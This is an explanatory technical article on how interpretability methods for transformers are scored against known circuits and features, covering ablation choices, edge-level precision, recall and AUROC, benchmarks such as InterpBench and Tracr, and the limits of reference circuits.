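# Metrics for scoring recovered circuits and features against known structure

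## Circuits, features and where a known answer comes from

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers mainly claim either that a particular set of components and connections (a circuit) carries out a particular task, or that a direction in the space of the network's internal signals (a feature) represents some property of the input. For an ordinary network, nobody has a correct answer to check these claims against, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers without anyone writing down the resulting method. Researchers have therefore built or chosen cases where they know the answer beforehand, or think they do, and have devised scores for how close an interpretability method comes to it.

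### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between token positions. A head assigns a weight to each position in the text so far, then uses these weights to copy over a transformed version of the information there. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

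One might expect each layer to hand its result to the next and no further. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the arrangement differently. Each position has a running total, the residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and the output of every component so far. Each component takes its input from that total and adds its own output back in. So in a network of two layers, with one head and one MLP per layer, the input to the second MLP is

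embedding + head 1 + MLP 1 + head 2

and the contribution of head 1 is still in the sum, one layer later, unless some other component has cancelled it. Any earlier component can in this way feed any later one directly.

The computational graph represents this. Its nodes are the components, plus the embedding at one end and the output at the other, and its edges are the connections that carry signals between them. The two-layer network above has six nodes. It would have five edges if signals passed only from each node to the next, but a residual stream connects every node to every later one, which makes fifteen edges.

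*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can choose how finely to draw the graph. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model widely studied in interpretability research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP. A graph with one node for each head and MLP, plus an input node and an output node, has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. But each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it copies. Counting edges into each of these inputs separately raises the total to 32,491, consistent with the paper's rounded figure of 32,000. Even finer graphs have a node for each neuron, or a separate copy of every component for each token position.

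### Circuits and ablations

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that is claimed to carry out a given task. The most common task in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with GPT-2 Small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) that the model assigns to "Mary" minus the one it assigns to "John". GPT-2 Small scores the correct name higher on 99.3% of such prompts, so it does have an ability that a circuit could explain. Researchers still use the task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

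A subgraph cannot run on its own, because its nodes need input from the rest of the network. To find out what it does, the experimenter runs the whole network and overwrites the signals from everything outside the subgraph. Overwriting a signal is called ablation, and there are three common kinds. Suppose a head's output (a single number, for simplicity) is 4 on the Mary and John prompt, averages 3 over a reference set of prompts, and is 1 on another prompt.

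- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of the 4.
- Mean ablation puts in the average, 3.
- Resample ablation puts in the value from the other prompt, 1.

Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's usual output as a rough constant, so zero ablation can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found it noisy and used means instead. A mean removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so the reference set needs some care. They averaged over prompts that have the same grammar as the IOI prompts but use three unrelated names, so that no single answer is sensible. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is much of the information needed for the task.

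Resample ablation is also called interchange intervention or counterfactual patching, among other names. The argument for it is that the network produces the substituted value on some input, whereas it may never produce a zero or an average. But the choice of the second prompt affects what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an example in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, where an IOI prompt is paired with a copy that has one name swapped for a random one. This tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it comes up with the right name.

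All three kinds of ablation work on edges as well as nodes. Ablating a node changes its output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes that output for only one receiver. The experimenter can do this because the receiver's input is a sum, and a single term can be replaced.

### Features and dictionaries

Identifying a circuit of heads and MLPs does not explain what the signals between them mean. Individual neurons are hard to interpret too, because most do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, provided that few are active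 at once.

On this picture a feature is a direction, and a vector of internal activity (an activation) is a weighted sum of a few such directions. Bricken and colleagues write it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation, b a constant vector, each d a direction of length 1, and each f the strength of that feature on the input at hand, zero for most features most of the time. A dictionary is a learned set of such directions, and a latent is one member of it. ("Feature" is best kept for what is really in the network, or in the data, and "latent" for what a method comes up with. The literature is loose about this.)

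The most common way to learn a dictionary is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a combination of a few dictionary directions. The encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, which gives the strengths f. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the basic version, training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.

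Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be rebuilt exactly as 2 times the third direction, or as 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. The strengths sum to 2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the penalty favours the single direction. If the activation came from the first two features occurring together, that answer is wrong, and nothing in the training objective would reveal the error.

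The size of the dictionary is also a choice. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. They declined to say whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Real language models have no list of true features that could settle this.

### Where the known answer comes from

The most direct way to know a network's structure is to write the network yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that produces transformer weights from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The compiler first represents the program as a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It translates operations on single positions into MLPs and operations that combine positions into attention heads, then assigns these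 to layers in a workable order. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and then writes out the weight matrices.

The running example is a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The program has an intermediate variable, is_x, which is 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. In the compiled network, an MLP computes is_x and an attention head in the next layer averages it over the positions so far. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLPs. The reference circuit, which counts as the correct answer, therefore runs from the tokens through the first MLP and the second attention layer to the output.

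Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions by training a projection, which produces superposition, but components that did nothing before compression still do nothing. A method could therefore score well on compiled networks by exploiting properties that trained networks lack.

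Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, took a middle course by training networks to follow a given circuit. They started with a reference network, usually compiled by Tracr, and an untrained transformer. The transformer had up to four heads per layer, whereas compiled networks usually have one or two. They assigned each working head in the reference network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer. Some heads were left unassigned, and a good method should exclude them from the circuit it recovers.

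Training then uses three losses. The first, which is central to an earlier technique called interchange intervention training, overwrites an assigned component with its value on a second input, does the same to its counterpart in the reference network, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. The second penalises wrong answers when no component has been overwritten. Neither loss stops the leftover components, those not assigned to the circuit, from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three nodes that should compute 3x + 2, with only one node assigned to the circuit. That node can respond correctly to every swap while the other two also affect the output. The third loss, the "strictness" loss, addresses this by overwriting a leftover component with its value on another input and penalising any departure from the correct answer. The leftover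 components can then add a constant to the result but nothing that varies with the input, at least on inputs like those used in training. Gupta and colleagues call the procedure strict interchange intervention training.

The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 models. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs for tasks such as reversing a sequence or marking the numbers divisible by 3. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from an earlier collection, TracrBench. The remaining model performs a simplified version of IOI. It has six layers of four heads each, and its circuit has three steps. All 86 models are very small, and each does a single task. Mueller and colleagues trained a model the same way for MIB, to have one IOI network whose edges they knew for certain.

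A shortcut for features is to generate the activations directly, without a network. The AI company Conjecture did this early on, in the interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, using twice as many random directions as dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, work on a larger scale, drawing 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and pushing them slightly apart. To make each activation, they choose which features are on and draw a strength for each. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. They then switch off any feature whose parent is off, so that "poodle" can occur only with "dog", and allow at most one of several sibling features to stay on. Finally, they multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results and a constant vector. On average, 34 features are on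 at a time.

An SAE trained on these activations should ideally return the original directions. It cannot return all of them, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 latents. They reason that real language models probably also have more features than any dictionary can hold. The data don't come from a network's computation, so they can show whether a method finds directions but not whether a network uses them.

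The last source is earlier human work on networks that nobody designed. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour back from the output of GPT-2 Small, checking at each step which heads affected the ones they had already found, and identified 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name. Conmy and colleagues used this circuit and a few similar ones as the correct answers for testing automatic methods. Another of these circuits handles prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. Such circuits have the great advantage of coming from a real language model, but as research findings they can be incomplete or hold only under the ablation their discoverers used.

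### What a score can measure

Even with a known answer, one can check several things about a claim, and the compiled network for fractions of "x" is simple enough to show them side by side.

Suppose a method returns a circuit for the model. To check whether it has the right parts, one can compare its list of parts with the known list. The circuit should contain the first MLP, the second attention layer and the edges that join them, and it should leave out the two idle components. To test whether the parts reproduce the behaviour, one can ablate everything outside the circuit, feed in a, x, b, x, and see whether the output is still 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

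A stricter check is whether the recovered components carry the right intermediate values. If the first MLP computes is_x, replacing its output with the output it would give on the input x, a, b, x should change the final answer to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, just as changing the variable would in the program. If the method returns directions instead of components, one can check whether any of them points along the dimension Tracr reserved for is_x.

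The first and last of these checks give structural scores, which compare the recovered parts with the reference parts without running the network. The other two give causal scores, which come from changing internal signals and observing the output. The checks also differ in what one has to know beforehand. Checking parts requires a reference circuit, and checking directions requires the true directions. Checking intermediate values requires a known algorithm, but not a list of the components that implement it. Checking behaviour requires only the full network, so researchers can apply it to any language model, even one without a reference circuit.

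## Edge overlap, ROC curves and precision-recall

The most direct structural check is whether the recovered and reference circuits both include or both omit each edge of the computational graph. Conmy and colleagues framed circuit discovery as a classification problem in which an edge is positive if it belongs to the circuit and negative if it does not. The resulting scores are the standard ones used for medical tests and search engines. They are easy to compute, but because a circuit is usually a small part of its graph, some of them make the recovered circuit look much better than it is.

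### Counting right and wrong edges

Each candidate edge falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is in both circuits and a true negative (TN) is in neither. A false positive (FP) is only in the recovered circuit, and a false negative (FN) is only in the reference circuit. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- True-positive rate, also known as recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
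- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Jaccard overlap = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low. Jaccard overlap is the number of edges the recovered and known circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Reporting both adds little, since Jaccard = F1 / (2 − F1) and the two always rank circuits in the same order.

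For example, the compiled network that finds the fraction of "x" tokens has six nodes and fifteen edges when drawn with one node per component. Its reference circuit has three edges: embedding to MLP 1, MLP 1 to head 2, and head 2 to output. If a method returns four edges and two of them are right, then TP = 2, FP = 2, FN = 1 and TN = 10. Recall is 2/3, the false-positive rate is 2/12, precision is 2/4, F1 is 4/7 and Jaccard overlap is 2/5.

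### From ranked edges to a curve

Many methods score each edge without specifying how many edges belong in the circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP), for example, uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each edge would change the output. Keeping only the edges that score above a chosen threshold gives a circuit. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for the circuits at all thresholds.

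Suppose a method ranks the fifteen edges of the small network, and the three true ones come first, third and sixth. With the threshold above every score, the circuit is empty and the curve starts at (0, 0). As the threshold falls, edges enter in order of rank. Each true edge moves the curve up by 1/3, and each false edge moves it right by 1/12. So the curve rises to 1/3, runs right for one step, rises to 2/3, runs right for two steps, rises to 1 and runs right for the remaining nine. The area under it is

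(1/12 × 1/3) + (2/12 × 2/3) + (9/12 × 1) = 32/36 ≈ 0.89

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. For example, three true edges and twelve false ones form 36 true-false pairs. If the true edge ranks higher in 32 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 32/36, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

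A precision-recall curve comes from the same sweep but plots precision against recall. Its usual summary is average precision:

average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall of the circuit made of the top n edges. Recall changes only when a true edge is added, so the sum is the mean of the precision values at those steps. In the example these values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and average precision is 0.72.

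AUROC and average precision respond differently to edges that are easy to reject. Suppose idle components add twelve false edges to the network, and the method ranks all twelve at the bottom. There are now 72 pairs, with four still in the wrong order, so AUROC rises from 0.89 to 0.94. Average precision stays at 0.72 because the ranking above the new edges is unchanged.

### Methods that return whole circuits

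Conmy and colleagues also had to draw curves for a method that does not rank edges. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts at the output and works back through the graph. It replaces one edge's value at a time with its value on another input, and deletes the edge if this moves the circuit's predictions further from the full model's by less than a threshold. Each deletion changes the network in which the next edge is tested, so no edge has a score that holds outside the run. Each run produces one circuit, and so one point on the plot, so drawing a curve requires many runs with different thresholds.

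Unlike circuits taken from a single ranking, circuits from separate ACDC runs are not always nested, and a larger one can contain fewer true edges than a smaller one. Conmy and colleagues therefore kept only the points on the Pareto frontier, meaning the circuits that no other circuit beats on one rate without losing on the other. They joined these points with "pessimistic segments", which run flat to the right from each point and jump up only on reaching the next. A straight line between two points would be more generous, and represents the average result of picking one of the two circuits at random.

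The choice of interpolation matters most when there are few circuits. Suppose a method returns two circuits, one with a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a true-positive rate of 0.5, and the other with a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a true-positive rate of 0.8. With the empty circuit and the full graph as end points, the area under the ROC curve is 0.76 with pessimistic segments and 0.87 with straight lines.

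Pessimistic segments also lower the chance level. A single circuit made of a random half of the edges lies near (0.5, 0.5), and the area under its steps is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Conmy and colleagues report an area of 0.20 in one setting for ACDC on a compiled model that reverses lists. That is a poor result, but it does not by itself show that ACDC favoured false edges over true ones.

Another solution is to fix the circuit sizes in advance. Mueller and colleagues evaluate circuits at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges in the graph. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sizes for edge AUROC and joins the points with straight lines. This compares all methods at the same sizes, whether they score edges or return whole circuits, but it ignores any variation between those sizes. In a graph of 110 edges, the smallest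 in their test set, the first three sizes are too small to hold even one edge. The others allow at most 1, 2, 5, 11, 22, 55 and 110 edges.

On the small network, the grid gives circuits of 1, 3, 7 and 15 edges and an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the full sweep. The grid can also lower the AUROC. In tests by Tan and colleagues, ACDC's median is a little below 0.946 on the grid and 0.979 when the curve uses up to 16 circuits from ACDC's own sweep. The ranking of the methods also changes. An AUROC for circuits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many points the curve uses and how the experimenter joined them.

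### Few true edges among many

In Conmy and colleagues' version, the reference circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small has 1,041 edges out of about 32,000. If we round this to 1,000 true edges among 32,000 candidates, a method that finds 90% of the true edges at a false-positive rate of 5% would have a very good point on a ROC curve. It would return 900 true edges and 1,550 false ones (5% of 31,000), so the recovered circuit would have 2,450 edges and a precision of only 37%.

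In general, if π is the share of candidate edges that are true,

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. With half the edges true, the same two rates would give a precision of 95%. To reach even 90% with 900 hits in the large graph, the method could afford only 100 false edges, a false-positive rate of about 0.3%.

A circuit of 1,000 edges has a false-positive rate of at most 3.2%, even if every edge is wrong. Circuits up to the right size therefore all lie in the leftmost 3.2% of the ROC plot, and almost all of the area under the curve comes from circuits that are too large to be useful.

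AUROC can be high even when the top-ranked edges are all false. In an extreme case, if a ranking puts 1,000 false edges first, then all 1,000 true ones, then the remaining 30,000 false ones, each true edge outranks 30,000 of the 31,000 false ones. AUROC is therefore 0.97, but average precision is only about 0.31. A researcher who took the top 1,000 edges to match the size of the true circuit would have a precision of zero.

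That last figure is the precision at the reference size, where the recovered circuit has as many edges as the reference circuit. Precision, recall and F1 are equal at this size because each wrong edge in the recovered circuit means a correct one is missing. If a method cannot produce a circuit of exactly this size, one can use the largest circuit it produces below that size, as Tan and colleagues do, but precision and recall can then differ, so one has to report both.

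Chance levels differ between the scores. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 however rare the true edges are. For average precision and precision at the reference size, chance is about π, or 3% in the example. (Jaccard overlap at the reference size would be lower still, at about 1.6%.)

AUROC is the better metric to report when testing whether a ranking carries any information about the circuit, or when comparing tasks with very different shares of true edges. Precision at the reference size is closer to what someone reading the circuit needs, but it depends on a single cut-off, which is unknown for an ordinary network. Average precision also gives most weight to the top of the ranking but does not depend on one size, so it is a sensible default for sparse circuits. It should be reported with its chance level, because a value of 0.5 is much more impressive when 3% of the edges are true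 than when 30% are.

### One circuit with perfect precision

Precision and recall should be reported together. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 Small has to complete "from 1517 to 15" with a later year, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC chose 68 of the model's 32,000 edges and that all 68 were in the published circuit. Precision was therefore 100%, but this doesn't show how many of the circuit's edges ACDC missed.

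Precision is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero, which could not be luck with π below 1%. But the reference circuit has 262 edges, according to the appendix to the same paper, so recall is only 68/262, or 26%, and F1 is 0.41. ACDC did recover all five types of component in the published circuit, so recall by component type is 100%.

The count of 262 depends partly on how the published circuit was converted into edges. That circuit consists of groups of components with arrows between the groups, and Conmy and colleagues turned each arrow into edges from every member of one group to every member of the next. They also left out many connections from early layers to the queries of certain attention heads, because these would have made up more than half of the circuit. If they had included those connections, recall could have been about 10% or higher, depending on how many of them ACDC found,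 even though the model and the algorithm would have been the same.

The result also shows that a single good circuit may add little to the area under a ROC curve. With pessimistic segments, a point at (0, 0.26) guarantees an area of only 0.26. This run of ACDC used the task's own metric, the difference in probability between right and wrong years. Over a whole sweep with that metric, ACDC's edge AUROC was 0.46. When the objective was instead to keep the full output distribution unchanged, its AUROC was 0.85.

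### Current levels on InterpBench

The reference circuits in InterpBench come from training, so high scores there are easier to interpret. Gupta and colleagues first compared five methods on 16 of its models by edge AUROC. ACDC did better than Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns a mask over the components and uses a penalty to keep it sparse. The effect size was 0.74, meaning a randomly chosen ACDC result beats a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing result about 74% of the time. The researchers could not distinguish ACDC from EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs.

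The most recent figures are from Tan and colleagues, who reran these methods and added two of their own. One, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains a neural network on models with known circuits and uses it to score the edges of models outside the training set. The other adapts PGExplainer, a method for explaining networks that operate on graphs. For each model, it trains a small network to score edges so that the resulting circuit preserves the model's output.

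On 16 held-out cases, with the grid of ten sizes, GCL has a median edge AUROC of 0.946, and the middle half of the cases lies between 0.841 and 0.980. PGExplainer has a median of 0.950, and EAP-IG has a higher median than both. The 0.004 gap between GCL and PGExplainer means little, since GCL's median varies by about 0.014 (one standard deviation) between training runs with different random seeds.

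The table gives medians over the same 16 cases. Its AUROC column uses all thresholds instead of the grid, and the precision and recall are for circuits no larger than the reference circuit.

| Method | Edge AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
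| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

(The GCL row mixes two versions, because Tan and colleagues chose its settings separately for each way of building the curve. The last row depends on a rule for turning nodes into edges.)

In the median case 5.7% of the edges are true, so a precision of 0.5 is far above chance. It also means that half the edges in the circuit are wrong, even though the networks are very small and each performs one task. Even ACDC, with an AUROC of 0.979, misses more than 40% of the true edges, and about three in ten of the edges it includes are wrong.

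AUROC can also understate differences between methods. Tan and colleagues tested a control version of GCL that could not pass information between connected edges. Its median AUROC on the grid was only slightly lower than GCL's (0.926 versus 0.946), but in circuits no larger than the reference, its precision was 0.381 versus 0.534 and its recall was 0.300 versus 0.462.

Sixteen cases are not many, and the benchmark cannot supply many more. Tan and colleagues found that 48 of the InterpBench models had the same circuits as eight others when a head's query, key and value inputs were counted as one. They kept 15 InterpBench models for the test set and added one new model. Averaging over all 86 models would count some circuits several times and make the error bars too narrow.

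Results from a single model are even less reliable. Mueller and colleagues report edge AUROC for the one IOI model they trained with a known circuit. One variant of EAP-IG scores 0.81 and plain EAP scores 0.73. Random scores average 0.44 over three draws, rather than the expected 0.5, which gives some idea of the noise. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by ablating it, scores 0.28, which is worse than chance and worse than the methods meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the exact method is slow, and note that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

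### Vital and trivial edges

All the scores so far count edges without regard to what they do. AUROC averages over pairs of true and false edges, giving each pair the same weight. Missing the edge that transmits the answer lowers the score as much as missing one that hardly matters.

True circuits do contain both kinds. For each node in their 16 models, Gupta and colleagues measured how often resample ablation makes the output wrong. In 11 of the models, every circuit node has an effect of 1.00, so the problem barely arises. In another model, ablating the median circuit node changes 14% of outputs, while ablating at least one node changes all of them. In yet another, the effects range from about 0 to 1.00. These figures are for nodes, but the edges into a node with no effect cannot matter much either.

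An obvious remedy is to weight each true edge by its causal effect:

weighted recall = total effect of the true edges recovered / total effect of all true edges

Suppose three true edges change the output on 90%, 8% and 2% of inputs. A method that misses only the first edge and a method that misses only the last both have a recall of 2/3. If each edge is weighted by the share of inputs it affects, their recalls are 0.10 and 0.98. The same weights work for AUROC if each pair of a true and a false edge counts in proportion to the true edge's effect.

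Weighting edges by their ablation effect accounts for their unequal importance, but the score is then no longer purely structural and depends on the kind of ablation. In one of Gupta and colleagues' models, the circuit's nodes have an effect of 1.00 under resample ablation, 0.22 under mean ablation and 0.00 under zero ablation. Weighted recall under zero ablation would therefore be zero divided by zero.

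The effects of ablating edges separately also need not sum to the effect of ablating them together. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. If two edges back each other up, ablating either one alone does nothing, but ablating both ruins the output, an effect of 1. The interaction is then 1, and both edges get a weight of zero even though the model needs at least one of them. If the edges instead form a chain, ablating either or both ruins the output, so the interaction is −1 and the weights count the same effect twice.

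A metric should weight only the true edges by effect and count each false edge fully. Strict training drives the effects of everything outside an InterpBench circuit towards zero, so if false edges were also weighted by effect, a method could return the whole graph and have almost perfect precision.

ACDC and EAP select edges by measured or estimated effect, so weighting the reference edges by effect favours them over methods that look for the circuit by other means, such as GCL. Weighted recall is still useful alongside unweighted recall if the report states which ablation was used, because comparing the two shows whether the missing edges are the important ones.

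## How far the reference circuit can be trusted

Edge scores assume that the reference circuit is correct. The reference can contain mistakes, but even complete knowledge of a network does not determine which edges belong in the circuit. The usual test is to ablate an edge and see whether the output changes. The result depends on the choice of inputs, the value that replaces the signal, and the measure of the output. A different choice can add an edge to the circuit or remove one, even though the network stays the same.

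### The positional edge in X-Proportion

In X-Proportion, the compiled network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, Conmy and colleagues count four edges in the circuit. Three run through MLP 1 and head 2 to the output, and the fourth runs directly from the embedding to head 2. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) inspected the program in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that the fourth edge is used only to carry each token's position to head 2. Head 2 needs the positions to average over the tokens so far.

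Suppose the input is a, x, b, x, and we resample-ablate the fourth edge by replacing its value with the one it takes on x, a, b, x. This changes the edge's token information, which head 2 ignores, but not its position information. The output stays the same, so the edge does not belong to the circuit. Zero ablation erases the position information too, so the output changes and the edge does belong. Mean ablation would agree with resample ablation if the experimenter took a separate mean for each position. The network therefore has two defensible reference circuits, one with three edges and one with four. Choosing between them requires deciding whether working out the position is part of the task.

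The choice of replacement values had a large effect on published scores. Conmy and colleagues used the edges needed under zero ablation as the reference circuit, but in their main experiments the methods replaced signals with values from other inputs. In those experiments, ACDC's edge AUROC was 0.679 on X-Proportion and 0.200 on Reverse, the compiled network that reverses a list. When ACDC replaced signals with zeros instead, it scored 1.000 on both.

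Miller and colleagues kept resample ablation and redrew the two reference circuits to include only the edges needed under it. ACDC then recovered both circuits perfectly, as did Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Score for Pruning, which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. Miller and colleagues had also changed the last two methods to work on edges instead of nodes, which may explain some of their improvement. ACDC worked on edges in both studies, so its improvement more likely came from the new reference circuits.

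Perfect recovery is less impressive when the reference circuit and the method use the same ablation. It shows that the method searches well, at least in a tiny network, but not that the ablation suits the question. For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that includes the mechanism that decides to output a name at all. Mean ablation is better for studying only how the model picks the right name.

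The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. If every X-Proportion input were paired with another that had "x" in the same places, resampling the edge from MLP 1 to head 2 would change nothing, so the circuit would leave out the edge that carries the whole answer. Even changes that look irrelevant can affect which edges are selected. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the names in IOI prompts and found that EAP selected different edges, and that the circuits overlapped less as EAP kept more edges.

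### Keys made by hand

For trained language models, the reference circuit usually comes from earlier research and may contain mistakes. Conmy and colleagues concede that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out more important ones, and that this limits what their comparison can show.

Gupta and colleagues checked the IOI reference in GPT-2 Small by resample-ablating one node at a time on 10,000 prompts. Ablating a node in the circuit gives a wrong output on 2.8% of prompts on average, compared with 0.9% for nodes outside it. But some nodes outside the circuit have a larger effect than some nodes in it. For a quarter of the circuit's nodes, the rate is 0.8% or less, and 0.8% is the median for nodes outside it. Much of that 0.8% may be the model's ordinary error rate, since it prefers the wrong name on about 0.7% of prompts with nothing ablated.

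These averages leave out the first layer's MLP, which has an effect of 99.9%. The reference circuit omits it because Wang and colleagues did not study it. They reasoned that IOI mainly involves moving information between tokens, which attention heads do, and treated MLPs as part of the connections between heads. This simplification is reasonable for a human investigation. But if an automatic method returns an edge into this MLP, that edge counts as a false positive, even though the model can hardly do the task without the MLP.

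With an incomplete key, then, a false positive is just an edge that the earlier researchers did not include. Let P be the measured precision, a the share of matched edges that really belong to the circuit, and b the share of unmatched edges that really belong. Then

true precision = a × P + b × (1 − P)

Suppose a method has a measured precision of 0.60, and 95% of its matched edges truly belong to the circuit. If none of its unmatched edges belong, its true precision is 0.57. If half of them do, it is 0.77. Errors in the reference circuit can also change which method ranks higher. If all matched edges are correct, a method with a measured precision of 0.60 has a true precision of 0.64 when 10% of its unmatched edges belong, while a method with a measured precision of 0.50 has a true precision of 0.75 when half of its unmatched edges belong.

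Such errors are unlikely to affect all methods equally. ACDC automates much of the procedure that Wang and colleagues followed by hand, so it is likely to miss some of the same edges, and it loses no points for those when scored against their circuit. A method that searches differently may find real edges that they missed and get a lower score for it.

Missing edges are ambiguous too. The IOI reference includes a few "negative" heads that lower the score of the correct name. Conmy and colleagues could not recover these heads when the objective was the logit difference, and recovered them only at very small thresholds when the objective was to preserve the full output distribution. Missing them is an error if the circuit is supposed to explain what the model outputs, but it is less clear that they belong in the reference if the circuit is supposed to explain how the model gets the answer right.

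### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even a reference circuit with no mistakes may not be the only valid one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran every possible circuit with everything outside it deleted, and 85 circuits had perfect accuracy.

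Méloux and colleagues also looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. In further experiments, the median number of interpretations per network, summed over its circuits, rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, with no detectable further reduction beyond four gates.

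They found the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They exhaustively searched its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

The XOR network's 85 circuits need not be 85 different mechanisms, because a working circuit plus one harmless edge counts as a second circuit. The test is also lenient, since each output only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off, and this can add many circuits to those that come from redundancy. Suppose six edges add 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2 to the logit difference, for a total of 5, and the contributions do not affect each other. Of the 64 possible subsets, 50 have a positive total and so give the right answer. Only 7 have a total of exactly 5, including the full set.

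Chen and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that when a great many edges contribute to the output, different subsets of edges will have nearly the same total contribution. In their argument, these small differences will not change the prediction if the model's output favors the right answer by a large enough margin.

They also looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 directly. They started with DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep so that the circuit does the task with everything else set to zero, while the edges left out do it badly. They then added a penalty for reusing edges from a previous circuit. On IOI, this gave one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, both with 100% accuracy. The two circuits share only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. If the first were the reference, the second would have a precision of 7.4% and a recall of 8.3%. Across eight other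 tasks or task variants, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

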